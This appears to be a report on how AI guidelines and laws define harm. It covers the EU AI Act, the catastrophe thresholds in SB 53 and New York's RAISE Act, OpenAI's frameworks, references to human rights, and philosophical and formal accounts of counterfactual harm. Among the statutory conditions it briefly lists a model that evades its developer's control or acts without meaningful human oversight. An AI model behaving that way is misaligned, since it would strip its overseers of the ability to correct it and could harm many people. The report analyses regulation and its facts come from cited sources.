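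The ban on manipulation requires that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it does not specify the baseline for measuring the resulting loss. For example, an app might manipulate a gambler into losing 500 euros on its own roulette wheel when he would otherwise have lost the same amount on a competitor's. His decision changed, but a lawyer could argue either that he lost 500 euros, compared with not gambling, or that he lost nothing, compared with what would have happened without the app.

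The Act handles justification through exclusions, whereas Google weighed benefits against risks. A manipulative system that causes significant harm does not become lawful because it is useful or profitable. The recital exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy that follows medical standards, and does not treat common, lawful advertising practices as harmful manipulation in themselves. Such exclusions are easier to check than a promise to weigh benefits against risks, and easier for outsiders to criticize.

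The list was written for two bans and would need changes to serve as a general definition. It does not separately name discrimination or loss of privacy, the two kinds of harm that guidelines mentioned most often alongside bodily injury. The EU covers these in other parts of the AI Act and in its equality and data protection laws. A company that copied only the list into its own guideline would largely leave out both harms.

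### Numerical thresholds

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

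- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property.

The result must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

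The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and the same three conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold at signing in December 2025 as 100 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the key definitions closer to California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold in an earlier draft, which an analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes as more than 100 people. Both states thus halved the number, and New York seems to have done so for consistency with California rather than because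 of a new view of how many deaths make a catastrophe.

The three conditions make the laws narrower than the threshold alone would. The faulty ambulance dispatch system that caused 70 deaths in one night would exceed the threshold in both states, but it probably would not meet the full definition, even if it ran on a frontier model. Nobody built a weapon, and the system did not escape anyone's control. If a human dispatcher had caused the deaths by mistake, the crime would at most have been something like manslaughter, which is not on the list.

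Both laws also set a partial baseline, which is what a person could find without a foundation model, the type of general-purpose model the laws cover. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, whatever its results. New York's law disregards losses in share value, so a company whose market value fell by two billion dollars after an AI incident could not count that loss towards the billion-dollar threshold.

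In both laws, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess and describe in public documents. Neither law forbids a developer to cause a catastrophe, though other laws presumably do. Both states set a much lower threshold for reporting duties. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes even one death or bodily injury, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

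Companies have set thresholds too. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safety measures also address many lesser harms. It has since published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. This framework also uses the phrase "severe harm", but includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property losses from a single incident. The older framework's threshold is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers who see "severe harm" in a company statement have to check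 which framework it refers to.

OpenAI's older framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

In its newer framework, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice with biological and chemical weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline is worth copying because it is complete and has a fixed date. Without the date, a developer could compare each new model with those already on the market and find every time that it added little.

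### What thresholds leave out

A numerical threshold makes clear how much harm is enough, provided that people can agree on the count, but most harms fall below it. A wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error, a discriminatory hiring system and a leaked medical record all fall far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Counting only single incidents also excludes some very large harms. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week for two years, it would be involved in more than a hundred deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

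Legislators address ordinary harms in other laws and bills. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state laws and bills on AI, which deal with bias, discrimination and the deception of consumers. The thresholds suit this division of labour and become a problem only when someone applies them outside it. A company that adopted the statutory definition as its whole account of harm would have no reason, under its own guideline, to care about the wrongful arrest.

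According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's older framework counts a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A model that makes an old kind of fraud much cheaper to commit could be excluded just because the harm isn't new. Requiring that a danger be measurable also favours harms that are easy to count, which are not necessarily the worst.

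Political manipulation shows the difficulty. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk under that framework. OpenAI's newer framework includes manipulation again, as one of four categories of risk that the company assesses for legal purposes, and gives election interference as an example. But an election can be corrupted without deaths or property damage, so the numerical threshold does not help decide when interference is severe. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

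### The texts against the five questions

| Question | Word alone: Google, 2018 | List of kinds: AI Act, Article 5, with the Commission's guidelines | Number: SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what can suffer harm? | Unanswered | Individuals and groups of people | People and owners of property |
| In respect of what? | Unanswered | Physical and psychological health, financial and economic interests | Life, serious injury, property |
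| Compared with which baseline? | Unanswered, though "overall" suggests a total across everyone | Answered for the decision, unanswered for the loss | Answered only for information that is available elsewhere |
| How much is enough? | More harm than good | "Significant", judged case by case | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident |
| When is causing harm justified? | When Google believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | No weighing of benefits, but exclusions such as lawful medical treatment | No weighing of benefits, but lawful federal activity does not count |

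A drafter can borrow something useful for four of the rows. The Commission's list is a good starting point for deciding which interests count, and its exclusions are a better model for justification than a promise to weigh benefits against risks. A number is useful for defining the highest grade of harm, as long as the guideline also covers less severe harm.

These texts do not provide a general baseline to borrow. Each has at most part of one, designed for a particular problem such as manipulation or weapons. None explains how to decide in general whether a person is worse off, which requires an account of what harm is.

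## How guidelines use human rights in place of a definition

Drafters who leave harm undefined often refer to human rights instead. Depending on its wording, the reference can supply much of a definition or none of it.

### How common the reference is

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reviewed 116 non-binding documents on AI for the Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the European Convention on Human Rights. They counted a document as referring to human rights only if it explicitly called for promoting or respecting them, or warned against violating them. Sixty-two documents met this test. Non-maleficence appeared in 84, but the label was as broad as in their earlier survey with Jobin, so it also covered promises of security. Dignity appeared in 20, often alongside human rights, and none of the 20 defined it.

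The review does not report how many documents contained both non-maleficence and a call to respect human rights. The totals imply an overlap of at least 30 documents and at most 62, so at least 22 of the 84 made no such call. The totals also can't show whether a document that contained both used one to explain the other. Doing so would be natural, because the harms mentioned most often were discrimination, violation of privacy, and bodily or psychological harm, and each corresponds to a familiar right.

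Ienca and Vayena conclude that organisations in the Council of Europe's member countries refer to human rights more often than organisations elsewhere (57.9% against 49.6%). The second figure combines two different groups. In countries with observer status at the Council, the share is about 37%, and most of those documents are American. In the remaining group it is 17 of 25, or 68%, higher than among the members. The documents that leave out human rights are therefore disproportionately American.

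The review excluded texts by intergovernmental and supranational organisations, the bodies most likely to use the language of human rights. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) included some of these texts among the 36 prominent documents they studied in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 64% of the documents referred to human rights, but only five used human rights as the framework for the whole text.

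Four official texts show how much the job of a reference can vary.

### A source of principles

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a staff member in the group, supported the guidelines but called them only a first step.

The group began with the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and sorted the most relevant ones into families such as dignity, freedom and equality. It derived four ethical principles from these rights, and then derived seven practical requirements from the principles, including technical robustness, privacy and accountability. One of the four principles is the prevention of harm: "AI systems should neither cause nor exacerbate harm or otherwise adversely affect human beings." Although it is called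 prevention, this principle is mostly what Beauchamp and Childress call non-maleficence, since it concerns harm that AI systems themselves cause or make worse. The group links it to Article 3 of the Charter, which protects physical and mental integrity.

This wording specifies who can suffer harm. Harm can be individual or collective, and the group also asks developers to consider the natural environment and all living beings, so they would at least have to consider a marsh that a data centre dries out. The wording is less clear about which interests count. The group names dignity and mental and physical integrity, and a footnote adds intangible harm to social, cultural or political environments. But "otherwise adversely affect" has no limit, so it would also cover a novelist who was miserable for a week after a chatbot's honest criticism.

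The group sets no baseline or minimum. Its standard for justification is close to Google's from 2018, in that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. It adds that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. Google also ruled out some uses regardless of their benefits, including those whose purpose contravenes human rights principles.

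Article 3 of the Charter protects a particular interest, and courts have interpreted it. The principle derived from it has no such case law and covers any adverse effect on anyone, so a drafter who copies only the principle loses most of what the right could have contributed.

### A limit on permitted use

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021 (UNESCO, 2021). Member states apply it voluntarily. Its first principle is titled "Proportionality and Do No Harm", and the two parts of the title serve different purposes.

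The proportionality half of UNESCO's principle requires anyone who chooses an AI method to justify the choice. The method must be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, suit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis, and "its use must not violate or abuse human rights". UN documents usually use "violate" only for states, so "abuse" extends the rule to companies. UNESCO also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

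The other half requires precaution where there may be "any harm to human beings, human rights and fundamental freedoms", to communities and society, or to the environment and ecosystems. Someone must assess the risk and take measures to prevent the harm. UNESCO does not define harm here. Elsewhere in the *Recommendation*, it says that no person or community should be harmed or subordinated, "whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally".

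UNESCO specifies who or what can suffer harm, and this includes the marsh. It uses six adverbs to cover a very broad range of interests. It gives no baseline, and the phrase "any harm" implies that there is no minimum.

The human rights limit best answers the question of justification. It rules out any use that violates rights, whatever the benefits, but a justified interference is not a violation, so deciding whether a use violates a right involves some weighing. UNESCO's conditions for limiting a right are a lawful basis, reasonableness, necessity and proportionality. A police force that wants to use face recognition therefore has to show that the law allows it and that a less intrusive method would not achieve the same aim, even if the benefits are large.

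UNESCO lists human rights alongside people, communities and ecosystems as things that can be harmed, and this part of its wording is best not copied. A right has no interests, so only its holder can be made worse off. The phrase "harm to human rights" therefore confuses who is harmed with in what respect they are harmed, and it leaves unclear whether a person must have lost anything for there to be harm.

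### One item in a list of harms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in May 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
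- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- "violations of human rights or a breach of obligations under the applicable law" that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The third item, human rights, covers harms that the rest of the list might miss. For example, a hiring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin injures nobody and damages no property, so without this item it might not count as an incident.

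The OECD specifies who can suffer harm and in what respect, although disrupted infrastructure is better described as a cause of harm. It classes a near miss as a hazard, not an incident, and so avoids the mistake of counting possible causes as harms, at least in that respect. It states no baseline and sets no minimum for an ordinary incident, but it has a separate category for serious incidents, including deaths and serious violations of human rights.

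Whether justified harm counts depends on the item. The word "violations" in the third item excludes justified interferences, so if police lawfully arrest a suspect after a correct face match, the arrest is not an incident under that item. The first item has no such exclusion. Read literally, it would include an injury that a surgical robot inflicts during a necessary operation to which the patient consented. The OECD surely did not intend this, but a drafter who borrows the list should say whether justified harm counts under every item or only under one.

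In practice, rights violations are also harder to record than physical injuries. Someone recording incidents can usually tell from a news report that a person broke a leg, but a court normally has to decide whether a person's rights were violated. That may take years, if anyone brings a case. Until then, the person keeping the record has to guess or write "alleged".

### A binding duty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the treaty that comes closest to making the reference to human rights binding. Article 4 requires each party to ensure that activities in the life cycle of AI systems are "consistent with obligations to protect human rights, as enshrined in applicable international law" and in its domestic law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international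 treaty of its kind.

The Council of Europe convention does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

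The convention defines AI systems but not harm, and it leaves most of the five questions to existing human rights law. It protects rights holders, along with democracy and the rule of law. The rights people hold determine what counts as harm, and the usual human rights rules determine when an interference is justified. Parties must take account of the severity and probability of possible impacts, but the convention sets no threshold for how much harm is enough and no baseline for comparison.

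This is a reasonable approach for a treaty between states, because it can rely on obligations the states already have. Companies have far fewer such obligations. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but for other private actors, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch register so far, Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors directly, the EU will do so by implementing its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The same company could therefore have different duties in Norway and Ukraine for the same harm.

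### The charge that the reference is rhetoric

A reference to human rights can also add nothing to a guideline, and Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons (2021), in *Emerging Consensus on ‘Ethical AI’*, argue that this is common. They chose 15 guidelines from the documents that the Harvard study had found strong on human rights, so their results should show the practice at its best.

They checked whether each guideline rested on international human rights law, and whether it included three principles that human rights bodies apply to every right: equality and non-discrimination, participation, and accountability. They also looked at privacy, because almost every guideline mentions it. Following the UN's human rights office, they divided accountability into three elements:

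- responsibility, which means that someone has the duty to protect the right;
- answerability, which means that this person or body has to explain its decisions;
- enforceability, which means that there is a way to enforce the duty and a remedy for the people harmed.

Seven of the 15 guidelines used a human rights framework and eight used an ethics framework, according to figures Gibbons gave at a seminar. The proceedings appeared as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2022), from CNDH, Morocco's national human rights council. Most of the guidelines recognised that AI could violate rights or cause harm and that preventing harm was important, but only those seven committed to using human rights law to prevent it.

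All 15 guidelines dealt with privacy, but only six treated it as a human rights issue. Most mentioned consulting stakeholders, which some equated with market research, and six recognised participation as a right. All 15 covered the risk of bias, but few proposed active measures to reduce it. All 15 also included accountability, but the eight with an ethics framework covered only responsibility and answerability, and offered no enforcement or remedy.

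*Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'* concludes that the ethics guidelines use human rights as "a rhetorical device" that hides the lack of enforceable standards. The paper calls this "ethics branding" and warns that voluntary guidelines are changing what people in the field understand by human rights. At the seminar, Gibbons said more bluntly that corporations are redefining human rights to suit their business model.

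The finding about remedies is strong, because anyone can check whether a guideline contains one. The claim about motive is weaker, because readers can't tell from the documents why a drafter mentioned human rights without a remedy. The drafter may have wanted to hide something, or may simply have believed that courts and regulators provide remedies and that a guideline need not. The test also doesn't measure the quality of a definition, since a guideline could offer participation, accountability and a complaints office without making clear what people may complain about. Gibbons acknowledges that even the seven better guidelines fall short in putting their principles into practice.

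### What a bare reference brings with it

Even so, a guideline that only tells developers to respect human rights is more informative than one that only tells them to do no harm, mainly because a list of human rights already exists. A company can claim that a loss of privacy is not a harm, but it cannot plausibly claim that privacy is not a human right. Chatham House credits human rights with clarity, international acceptance, and mechanisms for implementation and oversight. *AI governance by human rights centered design* calls the international framework "the most promising set of standards" for ethical AI.

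The list of human rights also comes with decided cases. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the police had used face recognition to identify and find a man who had demonstrated alone and peacefully on the Moscow metro. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to respect for private life, because such intrusive technology was not necessary in his case. It also found a violation of his freedom of expression. Someone judging a similar system under "respect human rights" can start from that ruling, whereas under "do no harm" they would first have to decide whether being identified is a harm.

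This is a good reply to the view that a bare reference to human rights has no content, but it proves less than its supporters suggest. Referring to "human rights" without naming an instrument leaves it unclear whether some rights are included, such as the EU Charter's separate right to data protection. Case law has limits too, since courts like the European Court of Human Rights decide cases against states. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives*, finds that the law on AI is "far from being fully evolved", particularly on the responsibilities of private businesses, which are the main readers of AI guidelines.

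Canca (2019), in *Why Ethics Cannot be Replaced by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, rejects reliance on the Declaration as a shortcut. She suggests that people turn to it because nobody seems to know what ethics means and a one-page document looks clearer. Her scepticism is justified where rights conflict. A platform that uses AI to remove hate speech protects some users from discrimination but limits what others can say, and a list of rights does not by itself settle how much the platform should remove. Such conflicts are a reason not to use the list alone, but they do not show that a guideline would be better without one.

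### Signs that a reference does real work

*Governance with teeth* (2019), a paper by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, recommends that companies identify duty bearers and rights holders, set out precise obligations and create ways to obtain redress. This recommendation and the results of Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons suggest checking guidelines for a named instrument, a named right, a duty-holder and a remedy. The table shows which of these appear in each of the four official texts.

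| Text | Instrument | Right | Duty-holder | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Charter of Fundamental Rights | Physical and mental integrity, for the principle on harm | Developers, deployers and users | Redress, in general terms |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Universal Declaration and a long list of treaties | Several, including privacy and non-discrimination | States and "AI actors", according to their role | Effective remedy against discrimination and biased decisions |
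| OECD, 2024 | None named, only "applicable law" | Fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights as groups | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | International and domestic law that already applies | Several, including equality and privacy | States that ratify it | Accessible and effective remedies for violations |

The OECD's definition can leave these blanks because it is meant to classify events, not to guide behaviour. They would be a serious problem in a guideline meant to restrain a company. The worst is perhaps a missing duty-holder. A strict-sounding rule such as "Human rights must be respected" lets the developer and the customer each assume that the duty belongs to the other.

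Suppose that a company sells a system for selecting job applicants, and that its guideline promises to "respect human rights". A better version might read:

*An employer that uses this system must not discriminate against applicants on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination can have a person reconsider the application within 30 days.*

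The Charter alone would not generally place this duty on a private employer. The sentence does so if the company writes it into its contracts with employers. Applicants can also learn from the sentence what they can complain about and what happens if they do.

But it does not settle whether a breach is always a harm. Suppose the system rejects an applicant because of her religion, and she also lacks a licence the job legally requires. The employer has broken the rule and treated her unjustly. She would not have got the job anyway, so whether she has also suffered harm depends on the guideline's account of harm.

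## How to choose an account of harm

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of harm, and since 2022 computer scientists have turned some of them into formulas. On one account, harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, so the applicant without a licence was not harmed by missing out on the job, because she would not have got it anyway. On another, harm means being in a bad state, so whether she was harmed depends on how bad her unemployment is.

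### Setbacks to interests

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg defined harm as a setback to interests, the account that Beauchamp and Childress adopted. He wanted a principle for deciding which conduct legislators may make a crime. An act sets back an interest if it leaves that interest in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been in. Feinberg gives a special place to what he calls welfare interests, such as health, a minimum of money and freedom from interference, because people need these whatever else they want from life. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* notes that he defines wronging people separately.

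Feinberg distinguishes harm from mere hurts and offences, such as disgust, embarrassment, disappointment and brief pain, which pass and leave a person's interests as they were. These become harm only if they are intense or lasting enough to interfere with something the person has a stake in. A novelist who is miserable for a week after a chatbot's honest criticism has been hurt but not harmed. If she becomes too depressed to work for months, she has been harmed, because her health and income have suffered. Feinberg still thought that the law could prohibit some serious offences, but under a separate principle. A guideline can likewise include a separate rule against abusive output that applies whether or not anyone is harmed.

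Feinberg's account needs a list of interests and a way to compare how each interest fared with how it would otherwise have fared. Most of the philosophical problems come from this comparison.

### Worse off than otherwise

Many philosophers define harm by comparison alone. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms people if they are worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes this more precise by comparing a person's actual situation with their situation in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, roughly the world that otherwise differs least from ours. The account needs no list of harms and applies equally to a broken leg, a lost job and a stolen password. On this account, the size of a harm is the difference between the two situations. But the account has trouble with three kinds of case.

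Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp instead of a nearby camp of rebels, who were about to kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the drone did not harm them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause of death acts before another can. Few people would accept the conclusion, and it would create a loophole in an AI guideline. If a fraudster clones a voice with one company's model and would otherwise have used a competitor's, the victim is no worse off than without the first company's model. That company could therefore claim its model did no harm, and the competitor could claim the same if its model were used instead.

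In the standard example of failing to help, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with them, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a company that decides against giving away its tutoring software harms every pupil the software would have helped. This removes the distinction between non-maleficence and beneficence, because a duty not to harm anybody would also require helping everybody.

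The remaining case, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, concerns people who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose that a fertility clinic uses AI to choose among embryos, and a bug makes it choose one that develops into a blind child. Without the bug, the parents would have had a different child, and the blind child would never have existed. She has a good life, so the bug has not made her worse off. Many people still feel that the clinic is at fault.

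Feinberg's test for a setback makes the same comparison, so it runs into the same difficulties unless the drafter states a different baseline.

### Bad states and lost goods

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects the comparison. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she treats harm as being in a bad state, such as pain, injury or disability, in which a person's circumstances conflict badly with their will. In her example, a rich man drops gold cubes worth millions from a plane as gifts. One cube breaks the arm of a man on the ground, who keeps the gold. He may be better off overall, and even glad that it happened, but on Shiffrin's view he has still been harmed, because a large benefit can compensate for a harm without cancelling it.

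On Shiffrin's account, the drone harmed the refugees, as expected, because it put them in a terrible state whatever the rebels were planning. Robin is not in a bad state without golf clubs, so Batman did not harm him. The blind child has suffered harm if blindness is a bad state. Many blind people would dispute that it is, and anyone basing a guideline on this account would have to decide whether they are right.

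The main weakness of defining harm as a list of bad states is that it can miss people who lose something but are still well off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich and hardly in a bad state. Such a list can also be too broad. The paper quotes a similar account by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that includes causing "mental or physical discomfort", which would mean that the chatbot harmed the novelist.

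Matthew Hanser's *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) defines harm as the loss of a basic good. Basic goods are mainly physical and mental powers, such as sight, that people need for almost any kind of good life. People suffer a level-1 harm when they lose some of a basic good, as when a patient goes blind. They suffer a level-2 harm when something prevents them from gaining some of a basic good, as when a software failure stops an operation that would have restored a blind patient's sight.

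On Hanser's account, the refugees suffered harm because they lost every basic good they had. Robin lost nothing, and neither did the blind child, who never had sight. Richens and colleagues object that the account identifies who was harmed but not what caused the harm, so it cannot distinguish deaths caused by a doctor from deaths caused by a disease. A drafter could fix this by adding a rule about causes. The narrow range of basic goods is a bigger problem for AI, where many complaints are about money, privacy or reputation.

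### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula that software can use. They compare what a system did with a default action, which need not be doing nothing:

harm = expected value of max{0, U(ā, x, Y(ā)) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the action the system took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, such as a patient's medical history.
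- y is the outcome that occurred.
- Y(ā) is the outcome the same person would have had under the default action.
- U is utility, a number for how good the result is for that person.

Nobody can observe Y(ā), so a causal model has to supply the probability of each of its possible outcomes, and the expected value weights each outcome by its probability. The max sets the result to zero for people who did at least as well as they would have under the default, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Estimating an action's harm in advance also requires averaging over the outcomes the action might have.

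The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. In the model, recovering without treatment, resisting treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2 are independent of one another. The default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

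| Per 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Live but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

The harm of treatment 2 is the probability that a patient is allergic and would have recovered untreated, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. A system that only maximizes survival ranks the two treatments equally, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently favour treatment 1. To make a system favour treatment 1 too, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ (lambda) sets how strongly the system avoids harm.

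Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a simple statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on earlier trials. Compared with the dose that improved symptoms most, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement by only 2%. The formula is therefore usable where good data exist. They also prove, under weak assumptions, that for any objective based only on actual outcomes, some change in the environment can lead a system pursuing it to choose needlessly harmful actions. They do not show that such a change is likely.

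The default action handles cases where someone merely fails to help. If the default is that Batman keeps the clubs, he cannot harm Robin by keeping them. If Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over. For pre-emption, someone using the formula can leave out some of an action's effects. They would compare bombing with not bombing and ignore that the bomb prevented the rebels' attack. On that comparison, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

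But someone has to decide which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief who steals one dollar before a more skilful thief can steal two, and a person who shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. They ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented torture, although the two cases have identical causal models. Their verdicts are plausible but come from a moral judgement outside the formula.

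### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being, in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means actual causation, a technical notion that Halpern developed partly to deal with pre-emption. Under the ordinary test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Actual causation allows the same test with some other facts held as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths and harmed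 them.

The default utility deals with failing to help. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and not getting any doesn't leave him below that default. If he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would plausibly include them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. The definition doesn't help with the blind child, because no alternative would have been better for her.

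Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react to an alert. The car therefore steers into a fence, injuring him less severely than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues call this harm but not "strict harm", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If an alert counts as an alternative and Bob is right, the harm is strict. A guideline should not let a manufacturer rule out that alternative simply by leaving it out of the software.

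Richens and colleagues replied with counterexamples. In one, an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But the definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, and then the rescue succeeds. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have worked. This objection is serious because the same freedom to hold facts fixed solved the drone case.

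Another counterexample matters more for companies. A thief takes someone's money, and a colleague of the victim replaces it. If the default is the victim's original balance, the victim ends up no worse off, so the theft counts as harmless. By the same reasoning, fraud would count as harmless if the bank refunded its customers.

| Account | The drone kills refugees whom rebels were about to kill | Batman keeps the golf clubs | A bug leads to the birth of a blind child |
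|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Bad state (Shiffrin) | Harm | No harm | Harm, if blindness is a bad state |
| Loss of a basic good (Hanser) | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Harm, if one ignores the effect on the rebels | No harm, if the default is to keep them | No harm |
| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | Harm | No harm, if the default is to have none | No harm |

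### The inputs that no formula supplies

Both formulas need a default and a utility that they don't supply themselves. Richens and colleagues compare the default to the control group in a clinical trial, which the researcher has to choose. Beckers and colleagues say that the default depends on too many factors for there to be a general recipe for choosing it. The example of the two treatments shows how much the result depends on the default.

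| Method | Deaths from treatment 1 that count as harm, per 1,000 patients | Deaths from treatment 2 that count as harm, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, with no treatment as the default | 0 | 100 |
| The same formula, with the other treatment as the default | 160 | 160 |
| *Quantifying Harm*, with a cure as the default | 160 | 200 |

The middle row follows from the model's assumptions. Multiplying the 0.8 chance of surviving one treatment by the 0.2 chance of dying under the other gives 0.16, whichever treatment is chosen. With this default, doctors no longer have a harm-based reason to prefer treatment 1. *Quantifying Harm*, a later paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, compares all the options at once. For treatment 1, it counts the 160 patients who died but would have survived treatment 2. For treatment 2, it counts all 200 deaths, because the drug killed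 even the patients who would later have died of the disease.

*Quantifying Harm* objects that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so treating nobody would be preferable to treatment 2. This is right if the hospital considers only harm. But Richens and colleagues subtract harm, weighted by λ, from utility, which gives 0.5 for treating nobody and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2. Treating nobody scores higher only if λ is greater than 3, meaning that the hospital applies a penalty of more than three lives for each patient it kills who would have lived.

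The choice of default utility can also change the result. Suppose a patient can stay on medication that keeps an illness stable, or have an operation that will probably cure it but might be fatal. If the default is full health, the medication causes more expected harm than the operation. If the default is life on medication, which the patient has got used to, the medication causes no expected harm.

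The choice of utility can matter just as much. Sawant and Stensrud score the six outcomes in their tuberculosis example in different ways that keep the same ranking, then average the scores for each treatment.

| Scores, from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

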